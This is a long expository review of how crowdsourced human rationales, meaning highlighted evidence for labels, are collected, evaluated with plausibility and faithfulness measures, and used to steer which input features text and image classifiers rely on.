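# Crowdsourced Human Rationales as a Specification of What a Model Should Rely On

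## Rationales, and what it means for a model to rely on something

People who label data for machine learning usually give only a label, such as "positive" for a review or "abusive" for a comment. They can also give a rationale, which is their evidence for the label, by marking it in the input or writing it in their own words. Since 2007, researchers have trained models on rationales as well as labels, hoping to influence which parts of an input a model's answer depends on. Many of the rationales come from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

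Suppose a company trains a classifier to sort film reviews from one website into positive and negative, and in the training data every positive review and no negative review ends in an exclamation mark. The classifier could fit the labels perfectly by using either the opinion or the last character, and the last character is much easier to learn. If it learned the punctuation rule, it would classify new reviews from the same website correctly, but it would label most positive reviews as negative on a website whose users rarely use exclamation marks. The exclamation mark is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. Trying the classifier on the second website is an out-of-domain test, which uses data from a different source than the training data.

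The review "A slow start, but the acting is superb!" has ten tokens, counting punctuation. A worker who labels it positive and marks "the acting is superb" has left out the exclamation mark, which the label alone could not show. Such marks, on words or on regions of an image, are called a highlight. A computer stores the highlight as a rationale mask, with one number per token: 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0. If three workers mark the review and two of them include "acting", that word can get a value of 0.67 in a soft rationale, which allows values between 0 and 1. Combining several people's marks into one target is called aggregation.

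In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) created the same ambiguity in images of five by five pixels. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three top-middle pixels were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Their small network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. When they added a penalty for sensitivity to the corners, it learned the top-middle rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the data, or 50 if every training batch included annotated images. Training that penalises a model when its apparent reasons depart from human ones is called rationale supervision or, in many papers, explanation regularisation.

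Some reasons are not in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives an example in which one sentence has a dog running on a track and another puts the dog in its yard. A worker can mark "track" and "yard", but the sentences conflict because of a piece of general knowledge: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Annotators can state this in a written explanation, in their own words, but such an explanation can't be turned directly into a mask.

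### Three readings of a mask

A training method has to turn those ones and zeros into a requirement for the model. There are at least three options: the output must depend on the marked words, it must not depend on the unmarked words, or the marked words alone must be enough for the model to reach its answer.

A classifier can satisfy some of these demands and violate others. One that weighs both "superb" and the exclamation mark satisfies "use these words" but violates "ignore the rest". One that answers "positive" to everything satisfies "ignore the rest" and, on this review, "these words are enough", even though it violates "use these words".

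Ross and colleagues chose "ignore the rest", so their mask has ones on the irrelevant features. They measured sensitivity by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input feature changes. The gradient should clearly be near zero for irrelevant features, but nobody knows in advance how large it should be for relevant ones, because even a good model's gradient can be small there when an example is easy.

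Whether a method rewards attention to the right region or penalises attention to the wrong one can decide whether the training works. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on small pictures of clothing, each with a decoy square that indicated the class in training but was misleading in the test. An untreated network classified 58.3% of the test pictures correctly, against 89.1% for one trained without decoys. A method that rewarded attention to the right region left accuracy at 58.2%. A method that scored regions in the same way but penalised the decoy region reached 78.6%, and a penalty on plain gradients reached 89.4%. Rewarding attention to the garment does not stop a network from using the square as well. The reward method did help on a similar set of handwritten digits, where it raised accuracy from 78.9%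 to 96.6%.

Reading the marks as "these words are enough" leads to a different design, in which one component picks words and another predicts from those words only. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) tested human marks under this reading by training BERT, a small language model from 2018, on reading-comprehension questions and then giving it only the sentences that people had marked. Accuracy rose from 68% to 74%. The gain disappeared once about 40% of the marked words had been deleted at random, while adding an equal number of irrelevant words lowered accuracy far less. So under this reading, forgetting to mark a relevant word does more harm than marking an irrelevant one. Under "ignore the rest", a forgotten word does harm in a different way, because training then penalizes the model for using good evidence.

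Workers seldom learn what their highlights will require of a model. Wiegreffe and Marasović reviewed 65 datasets of explanations and found that typical highlighting instructions encourage short marks that suffice to justify the label, rather than a complete search for evidence. If "great" occurs twice in a review and a worker marks only one, the highlight is a valid justification. But a method that treats everything unmarked as irrelevant will train the model to ignore the other "great". That is safe only if the marks are comprehensive, meaning they cover all the evidence for the label.

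Researchers disagree about which existing datasets meet that condition. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, list the marks in FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, as more or less comprehensive. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expect them not to be. Both groups count e-SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, as comprehensive, but Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree because its guidelines accept some highlights that contain a single piece of evidence.

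For some labels, annotators have nothing to highlight. When a comment contains no personal attack, for example, the evidence for that label is the absence of an attack, so the natural highlight is empty. If the model is supposed to ignore everything outside the highlight, an empty highlight means that its output should not depend on any of the text.

### Attribution, plausibility and faithfulness

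To penalise a model for using the wrong words, a training method must measure reliance, the degree to which the output depends on a given part of the input. Attribution methods do this by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the main families. Perturbation methods delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Local surrogates such as LIME fit a simple model that approximates the large model's behaviour near a single input. Other researchers take scores directly from the attention weights, the numbers by which a network mixes information from different words. All of these methods began with classifiers, and Sun notes recent versions for models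 that generate text.

Attention weights are convenient because the model already computes them and a training penalty can act on them directly, but whether they measure reliance is disputed. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) compared them with gradient scores and with the effect of leaving each word out. According to the summary in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), attention and gradient scores often did not correlate, and completely different weights could often yield the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the weights inside trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the results do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case. Much of this debate concerned older networks with a single attention mechanism.

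*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the distinction central to this dispute, between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people; in work on rationales, it usually means how closely a model's attributions match human marks. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model used. If a classifier relies on the exclamation mark, an attribution that points to "superb" is plausible but unfaithful. An attribution that points to the exclamation mark is implausible, but it is the useful one because it is faithful and so exposes the fault.

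Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that learns to write explanations from human ones. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system reached its answer. Rationale supervision carries a similar risk. The penalty acts on attribution scores, so the scores can move towards the human marks while the model's output still depends on the same cue as before. Such training is almost certain to raise plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people do not know what the model used. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a method may be faithful enough for one task or group of inputs but not for another.

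### The standard measures

Most later work uses the common set of measures proposed in ERASER, which also put seven text datasets with human rationales into one format. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses these measures for hate-speech detection. In the film review, for example, the worker marked four tokens, "the acting is superb". Suppose an attribution method gives its highest scores to three tokens, "is superb !".

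Token F1 combines precision, the share of the method's tokens that the worker also marked (2 of 3), with recall, the share of the worker's tokens that the method found (2 of 4). Their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}} = \frac{4}{7} \approx 0.57.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either, which here is 2/5, or 0.40. ERASER applies it to continuous spans and counts a span as a match only if its IoU is above 0.5, so this span does not count. If the method had also picked "acting", the IoU would be 3/5 and the span would count as a full match.

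Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators after allowing for chance. If a second worker marks only "acting" and "superb", the two workers agree on 8 of 10 tokens, but 6 of those are tokens neither marked. Workers who marked 40% and 20% of the tokens at random would be expected to agree on 56% (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.55. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used with any number of annotators and with missing answers. Here it is also 0.55. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for their datasets, but these are somewhat inflated because for several datasets they compare each annotator with the majority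 vote.

The two measures of faithfulness need no human marks. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to label $y$ on the full input $x$, and $r$ for the rationale:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

If the rationale contains what the model used, the probability should hardly fall when the model is given only the rationale, and it should fall a lot when the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are therefore good, although Carton, Rathore and Tan reverse sufficiency so that higher is better. Suppose the classifier that relies on punctuation gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the whole review.

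| Tokens taken as the rationale | Token F1 against the worker | Probability on these alone | Probability without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the acting is superb | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| is superb ! | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| ! | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The worker's own highlight has perfect plausibility and the worst faithfulness in the table. The worker was explaining the label, not the classifier, so the poor faithfulness is not the worker's fault.

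Real models show a milder form of the same split. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention ranked the human-marked words higher than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect ranking), while LIME scored better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). LIME scored better on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, and attention was closer to the human marks in five.

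Carton and colleagues computed these scores for human highlights in six datasets and found that the highlights were often neither sufficient nor comprehensive for a model. In five of the six, human highlights had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, than for logistic regression or a random forest. The scores partly reflect the model rather than the highlights. One classifier was so biased towards "no attack" that it predicted this even for an empty text, so an empty highlight counted as almost perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by rescaling each score by the difference between the model's output on the full input and on no input.

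Deleting words also leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data, and a drop in probability may be due only to that. Training the model on fragments beforehand can instead make accuracy misleadingly high. When Carton, Kanoria and Tan did this with e-SNLI, accuracy on the marked words alone came close to 100%, probably because the pattern of marking revealed the label.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) doubt that sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is. They expected four small language models to do best on inputs where the rationale alone was enough. At the extremes, they mostly found the opposite, as the models were more often right on inputs where removing the context had lowered their confidence the most. They therefore treat the sufficiency score as a measure of how the unmarked words affect the prediction, and call it contextual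 impact.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. In the review that contains "great" twice, the two measures can conflict because one "great" may be enough for the prediction, but removing it may change nothing while the other remains. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by how someone will use the explanation. For a developer worried about exclamation marks, the relevant test is to remove the exclamation mark, which lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.55 in the invented example.

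## Experiments on how crowd workers mark evidence

The worker who marked "the acting is superb" might have marked only "superb" if the researchers had set up the task differently. To collect highlights, researchers must decide whom to recruit, how to word the instructions, whether to supply the label, what workers can do on the marking screen, which submissions to reject and how much to pay. Each decision can change which words get a one in the mask.

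Two experiments varied some of these decisions. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, took 100 items from each of two datasets, SST-2 and CoS-E, and had three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk mark every item under each condition. SST-2 contains short excerpts from film reviews, and CoS-E contains commonsense questions with five possible answers, such as what you are probably experiencing if you fall asleep at school (boredom). Chiang and Lee hand-picked items whose labels were correct and easy to infer, which made workers less likely to mark different words because they disagreed about the label. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, gave the same ten full-length film reviews to 332 people on Prolific, another platform for paid online tasks.

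### Recruiting and screening workers

Mechanical Turk lets researchers restrict a task to workers with a high approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that earlier clients accepted. Chiang and Lee tried minimum rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. On the commonsense questions, about 17% of submissions from workers above 80% were empty, although the instructions included a clear warning that empty submissions would be rejected. Among workers above 95%, about 1.7% were empty.

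Requiring a high approval rate eliminated most empty masks but not careless ones. At all three approval levels, Chiang and Lee found workers who marked only the first word, workers who missed obviously important words, and workers who marked mostly punctuation and words like "the". Some holders of the platform's "Master" qualification, which Amazon grants for consistent success, also did poor work throughout. Average working time did not reliably reveal careless work either. Workers with approval rates above 80% averaged 71 seconds on film reviews that should have taken about 40 seconds each, but roughly a third of these workers spent under 30 seconds and another third over 90.

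Careless masks are harder to handle than empty ones because a program can't detect them. A 1 on "the" has the same format as a 1 on "superb", and a training method will use both.

For the rest of their experiments, Chiang and Lee therefore built their own pool of workers. They offered ten similar tasks to workers with an approval rate above 95% and more than 5,000 accepted submissions, then kept those who took a reasonable time and consistently gave valid marks. They tried not to favour any one style of marking.

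That is hard to avoid when screening is automatic. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) describes a strict procedure for screening workers who rate dialogues. The study admitted only workers with a 100% approval rate and at least 1,000 submissions, gave them a quiz, and dropped anyone whose agreement with experts on hidden test items was below 30%. A similar rule for highlights could remove careful workers. If agreement were measured by IoU, a worker who marked only "superb" where an expert marked "the acting is superb" would score 0.25 and be dropped.

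Screening also costs money. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a labelling study on the pronoun "they", the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowd workers. They still had to pay all 41, so the price of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

Another option is to coach the annotators. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate-speech dataset with word-level marks, reports agreement of 61–80% with detailed guidelines alone. Agreement rose after the annotators attended extra guidance sessions and marked the data again. Some of that increase probably reflects fewer mistakes, and some may mean the annotators had learned what the organisers wanted marked.

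### The wording of the instructions

Chiang and Lee gave their screened workers seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague and asked workers to mark the words, or the parts, that support the label or are critical for predicting it. The fifth told workers to mark a word if removing it would decrease their confidence in the label. The last two asked for the parts that support the label and included four worked examples, which showed the fewest words that settle the label in one version and longer, complete phrases in the other.

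| Instructions | Film reviews: words marked | Film reviews: stop words among the marks | Commonsense questions: words marked | Commonsense questions: stop words among the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
| Parts that support | 32% | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 27% | 36% | 19% |
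| Removal test | 21% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Short examples | 36% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| Long examples | 45% | 28% | 38% | 24% |

The removal test gave the shortest highlights in both datasets, with the fewest stop words (very common words such as "is" and "the"). On film reviews, the long examples gave the longest highlights, but even workers who saw the short examples marked more of the words (36%) than workers given the same wording without examples (32%). Asking for "parts" rather than "words" made no consistent difference.

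These gaps matter when a model is trained on the masks. A training method that penalises reliance on every unmarked word would, on average, penalise reliance on 79% of the words in a film review if it used masks from the removal test, and 55% if it used masks from the long examples.

Chiang and Lee also computed Cohen's kappa for each pair of workers who had marked the same item. On film reviews, agreement was highest among workers who used the removal test and much lower under every other version. Two of those versions showed workers examples of good highlights, but this did not raise agreement.

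Agreement between workers with different instructions was mostly poor. Differences in highlight length alone account for some of this. If one worker marks 21% of a text and another marks 45%, including everything the first marked, they agree on 76% of the words. Chance agreement is about 53%, so kappa is only 0.49, even though neither worker has contradicted the other about what matters most. Chiang and Lee think this kind of nesting may explain why highlights from the removal test agreed fairly well with those from most other versions.

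Most of these contrasts disappeared on the commonsense questions, because agreement was high under nearly all the instructions. Chiang and Lee suggest that agreement was high because the questions are shorter and people share common sense more than they share taste in films. A finding about instruction wording on one dataset may therefore not carry over to another.

Sullivan and colleagues compared six sets of instructions, which included "the most important words and phrases", "ALL words and phrases", a request for words that would mean the same in other reviews, and a target of 10% to 20% of the words. The median participant in each group marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Both figures are lower than Chiang and Lee's, partly because these reviews averaged 225 words. The null result is compatible with Chiang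 and Lee's film-review results, because they also found no meaningful pattern among their four vague wordings. Their workers' marks changed when the instructions gave a test to apply to each word or a set of long examples. Asking for "ALL" the evidence didn't produce noticeably more of it, which is a problem for anyone who needs comprehensive highlights.

Individual habits made a larger difference than any of the six wordings. Among participants given the same instructions, a quarter marked less than 8.8% of the words and a quarter marked more than 18.2%. Kamp and colleagues call people who mark generously "lumpers", and point out that when only one person marks each item, that person's habit probably affects the quality of the rationale. When Sullivan and colleagues averaged the marks of 18 participants per group, the results under different instructions correlated at 0.91 to 0.95, but with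 only three participants per group, the correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.65.

### Whose label the worker explains

Chiang and Lee told workers the correct label and asked them to mark the words that supported it. Most highlight datasets are collected this way. Every mask for an item then supports the same answer, but some workers will be defending an answer they don't believe. For example, one set of instructions reproduced in Utrecht University's list of rationale datasets asks annotators to mark the reasons once a majority has called a text hateful or offensive. Annotators in the minority may have to find evidence for a label they just rejected. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an explanation from an unsure annotator may be no more than a guess.

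Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let Prolific workers choose their own label first. They argued that people often go wrong when they explain other people's choices, and that a supplied label may fit some groups' intuitions better than others'. For commonsense questions, they used nearly the same instructions as Chiang and Lee's removal test, but asked about confidence in "your chosen label" instead of the correct answer. Their workers marked 33% of the words, compared with 20% in Chiang and Lee's study. The choice of label may explain only part of this gap, because the two studies also used different questions, platforms and screening.

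Jakobsen and colleagues found that workers' marks overlapped less on commonsense questions than on reviews, even when all the workers had chosen the same answer. Chiang and Lee had found the reverse, using commonsense questions they had selected for being easy.

When people choose the label themselves, they may mark evidence for different labels, and those markings can't sensibly be compared or merged. Jakobsen and colleagues had six people mark each item, and for their comparisons kept only the items on which all six chose the same label. That left 152 of 263 film-review excerpts and 161 of 500 commonsense questions.

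Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer to collect the label and the rationale from the same person. Where that isn't possible, they suggest asking workers whether they agree with the label before they explain it. Researchers can then set aside rationales from workers who disagree.

There is some evidence that showing annotators the answer does little harm. In pilots for *Social Genome* (2025), people wrote out their reasoning about social situations in videos. Showing them the correct answer did not change how detailed, structured or coherent their reasoning was. But people might write equally coherent reasons for an answer they would not have chosen, and the participants did not mark words.

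### Clicking, dragging and units of text

In Sullivan and colleagues' study, the marking screen affected how much participants marked far more than the wording of the instructions did. Participants could normally click single words or drag the cursor across a phrase. When the researchers removed dragging, so that every word needed its own click, the share of words that the median participant marked fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. When they also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", it fell to 4.5%.

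People mainly stopped marking the context. One review opened by calling a film the "worst movie I have seen". When participants could select text by dragging, 9 of 18 marked that whole phrase. Without dragging, 3 of 18 did, and when the instructions also used the term "words", only 1 did, though all of them marked "worst". Adjectives rose from 17% to 37% of the marked words.

The shorter highlights were somewhat more consistent. Among participants who could only click, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 for those told to mark words and 0.29 for those told to mark words and phrases. Under the six original instructions it ranged from about 0.28 to 0.35, even though the same people were nearly unanimous about whether each review was positive. However, a model trained on single adjectives gets no guidance about negation. In "not very interesting", marking only "interesting" makes a negative phrase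 look positive.

Sullivan and colleagues asked some participants to mark evidence for the opposite label as well. The median participant marked between 3.5% and 4.8% of the words as evidence for that label. In two of the three groups that did this, more than 70% of participants marked at least one word as evidence for both labels. In an ordinary highlight, evidence for the opposite label gets a zero, the same as irrelevant words.

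Some designers fix the unit of text in advance. In FEVER and in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, workers select whole sentences. Every word of a chosen sentence then gets a one, and so would a telltale exclamation mark at its end. Other rules limit where people may mark. e-SNLI told workers to highlight words only in the second sentence of a pair labeled "neutral", so the zeros in the first sentence result from that rule and don't show whether the worker found those words relevant.

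### Rejections, payment and time

Chiang and Lee rejected any submission without a marked word, and Sullivan and colleagues did not let participants continue until they had marked one. This requirement catches workers who skip the task, but it also stops workers from leaving a text unmarked when they find no evidence in it. It did little harm in these experiments, because a clearly positive or negative review contains evidence to mark. It would force workers to invent evidence for a comment whose label is "no attack". Jakobsen and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out neutral texts, for which they consider highlights ill-defined, though workers could still answer "neutral".

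Paying per item rewards workers for speed. Chiang and Lee paid 8 cents an item, or between $7.20 and $9.60 an hour for someone who takes 30 to 40 seconds. Workers with approval rates above 80% averaged 22 seconds on commonsense questions, which works out to about $13 an hour, while someone who takes 71 seconds would earn about $4 an hour. Sullivan and colleagues paid $10 for a session that took the median participant 33 minutes, or about $18 an hour. Neither team varied the pay, so we can't tell from their experiments whether better pay leads to better marks. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a cost of £0.41, including fees, for each example annotated by three crowd workers, in a task about opinions on particular features of a product or service.

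Sullivan and colleagues found that labelling a review and highlighting the evidence took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and highlighting evidence for both sides took 3.8 times as long. Labelling and highlighting 1,000 reviews would therefore cost about as much as labelling 2,500, so highlights are worthwhile only if they help more than the 1,500 extra labels. Earlier researchers, including Zaidan and colleagues in 2007, had timed the work only informally. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues found that highlighting took almost no extra time for experienced workers who judged the relevance of web pages, so the extra time may shrink with practice.

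### Workers who use language models

All of these experiments assume that a person did the marking. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 had noticed answers that came from a language model. The respondents were volunteers, and those who had seen the problem may have been more willing to reply, but some of the other 56 may have missed it.

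The survey did not cover highlights, where AI use would be harder to spot. The 44 researchers most often relied on AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion, and a highlight has no writing style. They also treated high similarity between workers as a warning sign, but researchers usually want workers' highlights to be similar. If three workers all copied the same model's choices, their agreement would look excellent. Copying takes more effort when workers must click each word, but a browser agent could do the clicking.

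Some researchers now openly give annotators machine suggestions. In a user study of *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for annotating opinions about particular features, suggestions from a language model significantly shortened annotation time. For *Learning to Explain* (2026), two people checked a language model's highlights in 195 film-review excerpts, and their alpha was 0.84, far above the 0.3 or so that Sullivan and colleagues got from people who marked longer reviews from scratch. But two people who start from the same highlight will agree wherever both leave it unchanged, so the 0.84 partly measures how much of the model's highlighting they accepted. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that a language model's suggestions anchored people's answers on subjective tasks, and warns that crowd workers may be especially susceptible.

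### What the choice of wording decides

Researchers often use human highlights to rank attribution methods by plausibility, and Chiang and Lee checked whether the ranking depends on the instructions given to workers. They trained BERT on each dataset and applied five attribution methods. For each item, they selected each method's top-scoring words, up to the average number the three workers had marked, and recorded the highest kappa between that selection and any one worker's highlights.

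On film reviews, the ranking of integrated gradients depended heavily on the wording of the workers' instructions. This method adds up a model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. It ranked first against highlights from the removal test, scoring 0.47 to plain gradients' 0.42. It fell to third against highlights from workers who had seen long examples, with a score of 0.34, while plain gradients scored 0.41. Both comparisons used the same model and attributions.

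Occlusion, a perturbation method that removes one word at a time, is almost the same procedure as the removal test. Its best score was on that test, but was only 0.34. People's predictions of how a missing word would affect their own confidence did not closely match its effect on BERT.

On the commonsense questions, the wording of the instructions hardly affected the ranking of methods. Plain gradients and a smoothed version of them scored at least 0.55 under all seven instructions, and no other method scored above 0.36. This result is weaker evidence because the model answered only 48.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 91.2% accuracy on film reviews.

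Anyone using a published dataset would therefore want to know how its highlights were collected. Chiang and Lee checked the seven datasets in ERASER and found that none came with a complete account. DeYoung and colleagues, who collected new highlights for the film reviews, medical evidence and yes-or-no questions, described the workers and their pay but not the detailed instructions. For the yes-or-no questions, they required an approval rate above 98%, more than 10,000 accepted tasks and residence in one of five English-speaking countries. The CoS-E, e-SNLI, MultiRC and FEVER papers include the instructions but not the workers' qualifications or pay. Chiang and Lee did not check whether workers could drag across phrases, which mattered more than wording in Sullivan and colleagues' experiments.

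Wiegreffe and Marasović also found that dataset creators typically summarise their instructions in a phrase, such as words "supporting" or "essential for" the label. They recommend that creators publish the exact instructions or a screenshot of the interface, because later guesses about whether highlights are comprehensive are often wrong.

Full documentation would show a developer which specification the workers had followed, but not whether it was the right one. Chiang and Lee kept the film reviews and the screened pool of workers the same and changed the instructions, so the difference between 21% and 45% is good evidence that wording changes which words a mask specifies for a model to use. They did not train a model on any of the masks. High agreement can't identify the best wording either, since workers would agree perfectly if the instructions were to mark the first adjective. The removal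 test produced the highest agreement, but a worker who followed it literally might mark neither "great" in the review that contains the word twice, because removing one would leave the other. Choosing between short and long highlights would require training the same model on each and then testing it on reviews where the exclamation mark is no longer correlated with the label.

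## Comparisons of crowd rationales with expert and machine-made ones

Workers can all agree on a poor highlight, so researchers also check crowd rationales against something outside the crowd. They can compare the workers' marks with an expert's marks on the same text, or test whether collecting a rationale makes the worker's label more accurate or easier for someone else to verify. These checks can give different results. For example, a worker who marks only "superb" has given good support for the label "positive", even if an expert would have marked three more words.

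### Overlap with specialists' marks

Medicine has some of the best material for comparing crowd and expert rationales, because crowd workers and specialists have marked the same texts. *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes* (2018) describes a collection of 5,000 abstracts of medical articles. On Mechanical Turk, 579 workers highlighted every passage with relevant information about the patients, treatments or outcomes, and two medical students marked 200 of the same abstracts. The annotators were identifying information rather than justifying a label, but they faced the same decision as rationale annotators about which words count.

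Even the two students did not fully agree, which the corpus's creators attributed to the difficult, technical material. Individual workers agreed with each other very little, but the combined marks of several workers compared well with the students' marks. According to *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations* (2019), at least three workers and at least two specialists marked each of the 200 abstracts, so researchers can measure agreement within and between the groups on the same texts.

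*RedHOT* (2022), a collection of health-related posts from Reddit, has the same pattern. Its creators marked 100 samples for each stage of the task, and three workers also marked each sample. The creators agreed with one another more than the workers did, and the workers' combined marks came comparatively close to the creators' consensus. But the creators, who served as the experts, had also designed the task, so agreement with them partly measures how well the workers understood what the designers wanted.

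Workers who often disagree with each other can still agree closely with an expert when their marks are combined. Suppose an expert marks 20% of the words in an abstract, and each of three workers marks 70% of the expert's words and 10% of the others, with unrelated mistakes. The kappa between any two workers is only 0.34. The words marked by at least two workers include 78% of the expert's words and under 3% of the rest, and their kappa with the expert's marks is 0.79.

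The survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification* reports that low agreement between workers is common, but this doesn't by itself make their marks useless. Voting can correct workers' mistakes when those mistakes are unrelated, but it can't recover a technical term that every worker skips.

### Whether a rationale improves the label

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) tested the other kind of benefit in *Why Is That Relevant?*, and Kutlu and colleagues (2020) reported the same experiment at greater length. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a web page and a description of what someone was searching for, such as information on adopting a dog. They rated the page's relevance on a four-point scale from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant". The researchers compared these with expert ratings from TREC, a long-running search-engine evaluation programme at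 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The task had three versions. In one, workers only rated the page. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their rating. In the third, reviewers saw a previous worker's rating and excerpt, confirmed or changed the rating, and explained why in their own words. The researchers collected five ratings for each of 700 pages in every version, or 10,500 in total, and paid 5 cents per rating. They set no qualifications for workers.

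| Task | Agreement on the label (Fleiss' kappa) | Accuracy with one worker | Accuracy with five workers | Average time, experienced workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 0.61 | 65% | 84% | 27 seconds |
| Rating and excerpt | 0.79 | 80% | 92% | 29 seconds |
| Review of another worker's rating and excerpt | 0.85 | 85% (with one reviewer) | 96% (with four reviewers) | 26 seconds |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. For the accuracy figures, the scale is reduced to relevant or not relevant, and the ratings of five workers are combined by majority vote. Always answering "relevant" would have been correct for 54% of the pages, and a single worker who gave only a rating did not do much better. A single worker who also supplied an excerpt was nearly as accurate as five workers who gave only ratings.

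The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the results in the second row, so the improvement came from asking workers for them. They had expected this because inventing a plausible excerpt for a random answer should take at least as much effort as doing the task honestly, and because workers who know that someone can check their evidence may be less tempted to cheat.

The two tasks may have attracted different workers. Both paid the same, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that workers who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided that task. They checked whether experience differed, using the 43% of the data they still had. Experienced workers (those who had completed at least 20 tasks) did about three quarters of the work in both versions, and newcomers were also more accurate when they had to supply an excerpt (74.7% against 61.5%). Experience is therefore unlikely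 to explain the difference in accuracy, but the excerpt task may still have attracted more diligent workers.

The small difference in time applies to experienced workers, who were 8% of the workforce and supplied about half the ratings. Newcomers took longer to get used to the excerpt task. Each worker also copied only one short passage, whereas Sullivan and colleagues had participants mark words throughout a review and found a much larger increase in time.

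The first worker was wrong on 22% of the pages, and reviewers corrected 82% of those errors without introducing new ones. These figures imply 96% accuracy, which matches the result for four reviewers rather than one, so they probably describe the reviewers' majority decision. In one case, a worker rated a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to dog adoption but copied a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer pointed to that passage and changed the rating to "Definitely Relevant". Without the passage, the reviewer would have had no sign that the first worker had clicked the wrong button.

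Reviewers took 26 seconds to check a rating, almost as long as workers who produced one from scratch. The researchers had hoped that checking would be easier, since a reviewer could concentrate on the excerpt. Reviewers also had to write an explanation, so a simpler form of review might be faster.

An excerpt that helps with a label may still be a poor specification for a model. McDonnell and colleagues designed the task to get workers to choose similar passages, not to find every relevant one, so the excerpts are unlikely to be comprehensive. Excerpts make even less sense for irrelevant pages, because one irrelevant passage doesn't show that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Some workers entered "N/A" instead. Highlighting evidence for "no attack" is difficult for the same reason.

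### Using shared evidence to filter labels

The researchers also tried to find bad ratings by comparing the excerpts. They reasoned that workers paid by the task would tend to copy the first suitable passage they found, so careful workers should often copy the same one. A worker whose excerpt resembled nobody else's was more likely to have made a mistake.

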